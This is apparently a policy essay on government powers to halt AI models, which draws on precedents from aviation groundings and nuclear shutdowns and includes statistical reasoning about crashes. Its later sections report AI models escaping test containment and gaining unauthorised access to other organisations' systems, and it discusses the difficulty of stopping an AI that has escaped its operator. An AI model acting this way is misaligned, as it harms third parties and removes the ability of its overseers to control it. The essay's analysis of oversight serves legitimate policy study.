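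The best reply is that many of the most capable models are closed-weight, meaning their developers keep them on computers they control instead of publishing them. Lieu said he wanted his bill passed because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. A halt works on these models, as Anthropic showed in June when it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a halt is useful only before publication. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights from theft for the same reason.

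Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which is a different comparison from the one with nuclear power plants. Governments control bomb material mainly by limiting who may possess it, and an order to shut down a reactor is little help once someone has stolen plutonium.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium on AI development would work only if every government and every company in the computer industry obeyed it, and that some do not want to. If one country stops its developers, developers elsewhere may overtake them.

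That objection is serious for a general pause but weaker for halting a single faulty model. When the FAA grounded the DC-10, rival manufacturers' aircraft kept flying, but this did not make the grounding useless. Stopping a model removes the danger if other models lack its fault, but if competitors' models can do the same harm, stopping it mostly shifts customers to them.

Some people inside the industry think governments could also overcome the problem for a broader slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want the government involved because each company has reason to keep going unless the others stop, according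 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A domestic law could bind all the American companies at once, but binding the Chinese ones would take an international agreement.

### Stopping a service and stopping training

The FAA grounds aircraft that carry passengers, but an AI company can also create risk before release, while it is training a model or using it internally. The AI Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security stop a model from running or cut off its users, but does not mention training. Amodei's essay also focuses on release. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use.

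Nuclear law is a partial precedent for halting AI training, since the NRC licenses the construction of reactors as well as their operation, and Congress debated a halt to construction alone in 1979. Stopping a training run also disrupts the public less than stopping a service, because no hospital or business depends on an unfinished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in forced his company to pause model training, so a pause is at least practical.

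Evidence is harder to get about a model in training, though, because normally only its developer can see it. Once a model is released, thousands of outsiders can find faults in it. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would have to assess the risks of internal use, and the Secretary would depend heavily on them and on what companies chose to report.

### Carrying out the order

A legal power to halt an AI system is useless if nobody can physically stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares an AI kill switch to the emergency systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. An emergency system like this has to be in place before the emergency, and it can act faster than an official can sign an order.

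Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a moderately dangerous system that has escaped its operator's control but is running on identifiable hardware, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. Officials might not know where it was running, and in two recent incidents backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

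Colgan and his co-authors complain that current proposals cover who should decide on a halt but neglect how to carry it out. This is a fair criticism of the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, but less so of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the means to stop their models and Homeland Security to check that they had obeyed an order. However, both bills address their orders to a company, on the assumption that it still controls its system.

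### Critics of shutdown powers

Public fear is pushing politicians towards these powers. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. The Lawfare article warns that who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified "remain dangerously unclear". The two bills each name a decision-maker and a trigger, but they differ on both. If Congress passed both, two departments could claim authority over the same incident, although the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule might leave Homeland Security with little to do.

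Critics also fear that officials would abuse the power. Juan Londono argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's ability to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. The administration's feud with Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. But rejecting the bills would not remove the danger, because the government halted Fable 5 without either of them. After the June order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

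A good statute could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, time limits and a hearing, and makes the Secretary report each order to Congress within three days. It still gives the final decision to a politician. The Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice.

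Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen reject the idea more completely. Their Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes an AI that attacks air traffic control and locks its operators out by changing the passwords on its servers. They call such scenarios science fiction and a bad basis for policy. The July break-in was real, though far less dramatic, and a company that still controls its servers can use a switch to stop an incident like that.

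### Testing before release or supervising afterwards

Amodei's plan centres on tests that a model must pass. The alternative is continuous safety management, in which a developer keeps looking for risks and correcting them for as long as it uses the model. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach. It would require the largest developers to get an outside assessment at least every six months, but would not require the government to approve a model before release. If new information showed that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the assessor would have to report this within seven days.

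Continuous supervision suits AI because test results can go out of date quickly as users find new jailbreaks and developers add tools and abilities after release. Fixed lists of tests can also distract from the real danger. Amodei himself warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that minor requirements can take up nearly all of the compliance effort while the list omits major risks.

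Its weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the assessor. The NRC faced the same problem at Millstone and responded by controlling which systems the outside reviewers would examine in depth. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would give companies less chance to pick a lenient one.

Aviation combines design approval before the first passengers fly with airworthiness directives and safety management systems afterwards. AI regulators could also combine approval before release with oversight afterwards, but the balance should depend on how a developer releases its model. After a bad assessment, a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot do either once it has published the weights.

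## Observed failures and latent hazards as triggers for a halt

Most of the halts since 1979 began without a death, although critics often complain that safety regulators act only after people have died. Some of these halts followed a failure that killed nobody, others followed an accident to similar equipment elsewhere, and the rest followed the discovery of a latent hazard, a flaw that had not yet caused harm.

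| Trigger | Halt | What set it off | Deaths in the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | DC-10, 1979 | Lost engine and crash | 273 |
| Observed failure | Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures | None |
| Observed failure | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | 346 |
| Observed failure | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak | None |
| Observed failure | Cruise taxis, 2023 | Pedestrian dragged | None |
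| Observed failure | Boeing 737-9, 2024 | Lost door plug | None |
| Observed failure | MD-11, 2025 | Lost engine and crash | 15 |
| Failure elsewhere | Babcock and Wilcox reactors, 1979 | Three Mile Island accident | None |
| Failure elsewhere | German reactors, 2011 | Fukushima accident | None in Germany |
| Failure elsewhere | Hamaoka, 2011 (by request) | Fukushima accident and an earthquake forecast | None at Hamaoka |
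| Failure elsewhere | DC-10 and MD-10, 2025 | MD-11 crash | 15, on and around the MD-11 |
| Latent hazard | Five US reactors, 1979 | Error in pipe calculations | None |
| Latent hazard | Peach Bottom, 1987 | Sleeping operators | None |
| Latent hazard | Millstone, 1996 | Plant did not match its safety documents | None |
| Latent hazard | Five French reactors, 2016 | Too much carbon in steel parts | None |
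| Latent hazard | Tricastin, France, 2017 | Weak canal embankment | None |
| Latent hazard | Sendai, 2020 | Late anti-terrorism centres | None |
| Latent hazard | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | None |

Only three of these 18 halts followed deaths caused by the halted technology. The 18 are prominent cases, not a random sample, and the table leaves out halts that a regulator considered but never ordered, such as the one at Davis-Besse in 2001.

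The complaint fits aviation better than nuclear power. All six aircraft groundings followed an observed failure, and four of them followed deaths. The FAA does act on latent hazards through airworthiness directives, but many of these let an aircraft keep flying until its owner repairs it. Nuclear regulators have probably been more willing to stop a plant over a latent hazard because reactor accidents are too rare, and potentially too severe, for regulators to wait for one and learn from it.

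### What a count of failures can prove

A regulator can use a count of crashes to test whether an aircraft type is as safe as others. Suppose that airliners have 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights, and that a new type has made half a million flights. The expected number of crashes is:

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of no crashes is e^−0.1, or 90.5 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is 0.1 × e^−0.1, or 9.0 per cent. The chance of one or more is therefore about 9.5 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5 per cent. One crash is weak evidence against the type, but two would be hard to explain as bad luck.

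Real figures for the 737 MAX lead to much the same conclusion. Claims Journal reported that the consulting firm To70 put the 2019 rate for large passenger aircraft at 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights. The airline association IATA (2026) gives almost the same rate for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) gives a lower rate of 0.08 per million for the previous generation of 737s, but counts only fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft.

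The number of MAX flights before the grounding is less certain. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) lists two fatal losses at a rate of 7.12 per million departures, which implies about 281,000 flights. The Seattle television station KING 5 put the number at 650,000.

| Crash rate per million flights | Flights | Expected crashes | Chance of one or more | Chance of two or more |
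|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (illustration) | 500,000 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.18 (large airliners, 2019) | 650,000 | 0.12 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.18 (large airliners, 2019) | 281,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 0.08 (previous 737s) | 281,000 | 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.025% |

People examined the MAX because it had crashed, so these percentages exaggerate the evidence against it. With enough aircraft types in service, one will eventually have a run of bad luck. Boeing's 2019 summary lists about three dozen types. If each had a 0.12 per cent chance of two crashes early in its life, the chance that at least one type would have them is about 4 per cent. With a 0.6 per cent chance for each, it is about 20 per cent.

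A fairer test treats the Lion Air crash as the reason to suspect the MAX and counts only what happened afterwards. The MAX made roughly 110,000 to 260,000 flights between the two crashes, about 40 per cent of its total before the grounding. At 0.18 crashes per million flights, the chance of another crash in that period was about 2 to 5 per cent. That is still suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence against the MAX than 0.12 per cent. The FAA also had better evidence than a crash count, because it already knew that a false sensor reading could make the MAX dive.

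Counting deaths instead of crashes makes the problem worse. Wild (2024), in *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences*, compared the two aircraft families from 2008 to 2019. Deaths on 737s were 28 per cent higher than expected from the number of accidents and incidents, and the excess seemed to come from the two MAX crashes. The statistical result was very strong, but the test treated each death as a separate event, although people on the same aircraft usually die together. Arnold Barnett argues in slides published by the research group NEXTOR (2019) that if a 737 hits a mountain and everyone dies, the implications for safety are the same whether the aircraft was full or one-third full.

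A crash count also gives a poor forecast. The head of JACDEC, a German firm that collects crash data, said that without the grounding there would "in all probability" have been another MAX accident, DW reported. If the 387 aircraft had flown for the rest of 2019 and crashed at their earlier rate, the chance of at least one more crash would have been about 89 per cent. The FAA's risk analysis from December 2018 implies a chance of only about 3 per cent. The higher figure is extrapolated from two early crashes, and the lower one depends on the FAA's optimistic assumption about how crews would respond.

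### What a clean record cannot prove

Companies sometimes defend a technology by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that five reactors have each run for five years without an accident, a total of 25 reactor-years. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, a statistician looks for the rate, r, at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

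e^(−25r) = 0.05

r ≈ 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 accidents per reactor-year

With 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only rates higher than about one accident every eight years at each reactor. For any record without accidents, dividing three by the amount of experience gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that confidence level. Showing that a reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year would take about 3,000 reactor-years without one.

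Just after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, AirInsight's *Flying the MAX* (2019) tried to reassure nervous passengers by noting that the MAX had made 19,017 US departures from January to November 2018 without any "events". This record could not rule out a rate as high as 158 crashes per million flights. Even at the MAX's actual crash rate before the grounding, there was an 87 per cent chance of completing that many flights without a crash.

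The repaired MAX has a much longer clean record. By the end of 2025, the aircraft's lifetime rate had fallen to 0.27 fatal losses per million departures, with no further losses beyond the original two, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). That implies about 7.1 million departures since the grounding, and the current rate could still be as high as about 0.42 per million. The record therefore cannot yet show that the repaired aircraft is as safe as the previous 737s.

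Ordinary operation reveals even less about a flaw that only a rare event would expose. The pipes in the five reactors shut down in 1979 had carried their normal loads for years, but that did not show how they would behave in an earthquake.

### Measuring a hazard that has hurt nobody

Every complex machine has flaws, so a regulator that finds one before it causes harm must decide whether the flaw is serious enough to justify a halt. An agreed standard makes that decision easier to reach and defend. In 1979 the NRC could compare the stresses in the pipes with an engineering code, but at Davis-Besse its staff had no comparable standard for deciding whether the plant should shut down.

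France's nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), halted reactors over two latent hazards in 2016 and 2017. The first case began in 2015, when ASN announced an anomaly in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville. A search for similar faults found that steel parts at the base of steam generators in 18 working reactors contained too much carbon, which could make the steel weaker than expected. The parts in 12 of these reactors came from a Japanese foundry and were likely to be the worst affected.

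The utility EDF had inspected or was inspecting seven of the twelve reactors during planned outages, according to ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*. On 18 October 2016, ASN ordered EDF to inspect the other five within three months, which meant shutting them down early. The inspections would check whether each part matched the evidence EDF had submitted to show the reactors were safe. ASN's chief executive, Olivier Gupta, said "the safety margins are very large", even in an accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A deadline therefore made more sense than an immediate shutdown, and it let EDF stagger the outages.

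By January 2017 ASN had cleared nine of the twelve reactors, as it reported in *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel* (2017). It also gave EDF two more weeks to inspect Tricastin 2 because cold weather was threatening the electricity supply, but only after deciding that the delay was acceptable for safety. In its annual report, ASN concluded that France needed enough spare power to cope when a shared fault stopped several reactors at once.

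ASN acted more urgently at Tricastin, where the reactors stand beside a canal whose water is normally about six metres above most of the site. Its technical notice, *Earthquake resistance of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment*, explains the standard it applied. Engineers take the strongest earthquake on record in the region, here a magnitude 4.7 shock in 1873, and assume it happens right beside the plant. They then add a margin, which raised the magnitude to 5.2 in this case.

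On 18 August 2017 EDF told ASN that about 400 metres of the embankment might fail in the magnitude 5.2 earthquake, although it would survive one of 4.7. Flooding could then cut off power and cooling, and all four reactors could melt down within hours. ASN questioned EDF on 26 September and ordered the shutdown the next day, according to *Insufficient seismic resistance of a part of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment* (2017). ICIS's *Forced nuclear shutdown triggers EDF target revision, major increase in winter risk* (2017) reported that EDF did not think the reactors needed to stop during the repairs. ASN required the shutdown because EDF could not prove that the embankment would hold.

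ASN used the same earthquake to decide when the halt could end. After EDF strengthened the embankment, ASN's technical advisers checked that it would survive the magnitude 5.2 shock. ASN allowed three reactors to restart on 5 December, while EDF kept the fourth shut for maintenance (ASN, 2017). ASN also wanted the embankment to survive a more extreme earthquake, under tests introduced after Fukushima, but it treated this as an improvement that did not require a shutdown. It later set a deadline of the end of 2022 for that work and let the plant run in the meantime, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF ordered to extend work on canal at Tricastin*.

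ASN also considered whether stopping a plant would reduce the danger. It preferred to keep a neighbouring uranium plant running because the plant was converting a hazardous material into a safer form, and ordered better protection against chemical leaks.

### The June order and a moving standard

The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a halt triggered by a latent hazard, a reported jailbreak. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. It added that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

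Anthropic's objection has merit because every model's safeguards probably have some weakness. A standard under which any jailbreak justifies a halt cannot separate dangerous models from the rest. The absence of reported harm was much weaker evidence for Anthropic, since the public had been using Fable for only three days.

Anthropic's later account of its safeguards includes a goal that a regulator could test, which is to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. But this standard depends on what competitors have released. If several companies release equally dangerous models, none of them adds much to what attackers can already do, and no single model would look dangerous enough to halt. ASN's standard did not have this problem, because another plant's weak embankment would not make Tricastin's acceptable.

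### Intrusions that brought no halt order

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it later added a fourth case. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

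These were observed failures, and some had victims. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the OpenAI intrusion "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News. Yet no government appears to have ordered a halt over any of these failures. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the OpenAI case. Members of Congress proposed a new shutdown power, and OpenAI itself paused some training.

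In June the US government halted two models over a suspected weakness, but it did not halt the models that broke into other organisations' systems. There were some reasons to treat these cases differently. The intrusions happened during tests, and the Claude models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's first three cases to a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access. Withdrawing the public versions would not have corrected that mistake.

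A narrower order might have helped, such as a ban on similar tests until a company had shown that its test environment was properly isolated. The FAA similarly banned the maintenance shortcut that had damaged the DC-10 in 1979. It is unclear whether any US agency had the power to issue such an order for AI tests.

Anthropic arranged for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and agreed to give it access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's role resembles that of the NTSB after a crash, except that METR needs the company's consent. Investigators would also need to know how many similar tests ended without an intrusion, because four failures in a hundred tests would be a far higher rate than four in a million.

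### Acting on tests or waiting for incidents

The best argument for waiting for an incident is that it shows what a system does in the real world, while a test may raise a false alarm. If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would on average flag 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so about 16 per cent of its alarms would be real.

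A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If officials retested the flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first's, about 62 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. This favours a short halt with a quick retest over ignoring the first result or keeping a model offline indefinitely. ASN's steel inspections worked in a similar way and cleared most of the suspect reactors within three months.

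Waiting for an incident is hardest to defend when the first one could be a catastrophe. After two crashes, the FAA could still ground the remaining 737 MAX aircraft until they were repaired. A regulator could not limit the harm in the same way after a model had helped someone release a dangerous virus, or after thieves had copied its weights.

Officials can weigh this risk by comparing the cost of a halt with the harm it might prevent. A two-week halt that cost $100 million would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing an event that would cost $100 billion. But this reasoning can justify almost any halt if officials imagine a large enough disaster, and the German government came close to arguing this way for its 2011 moratorium. Officials need evidence for the probability of the loss as well as its size.

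Regulators can also act on failures that cause little or no harm, as the FAA did with the 787 and the 737-9. The AI intrusions of 2026 offered a similar opportunity, since they revealed real behaviour without causing a disaster. But a regulator can only act on such failures if it hears about them. The FAA never received reports of most of the earlier bearing failures on the MD-11, and Anthropic found its first three intrusions only when it reviewed its test transcripts.
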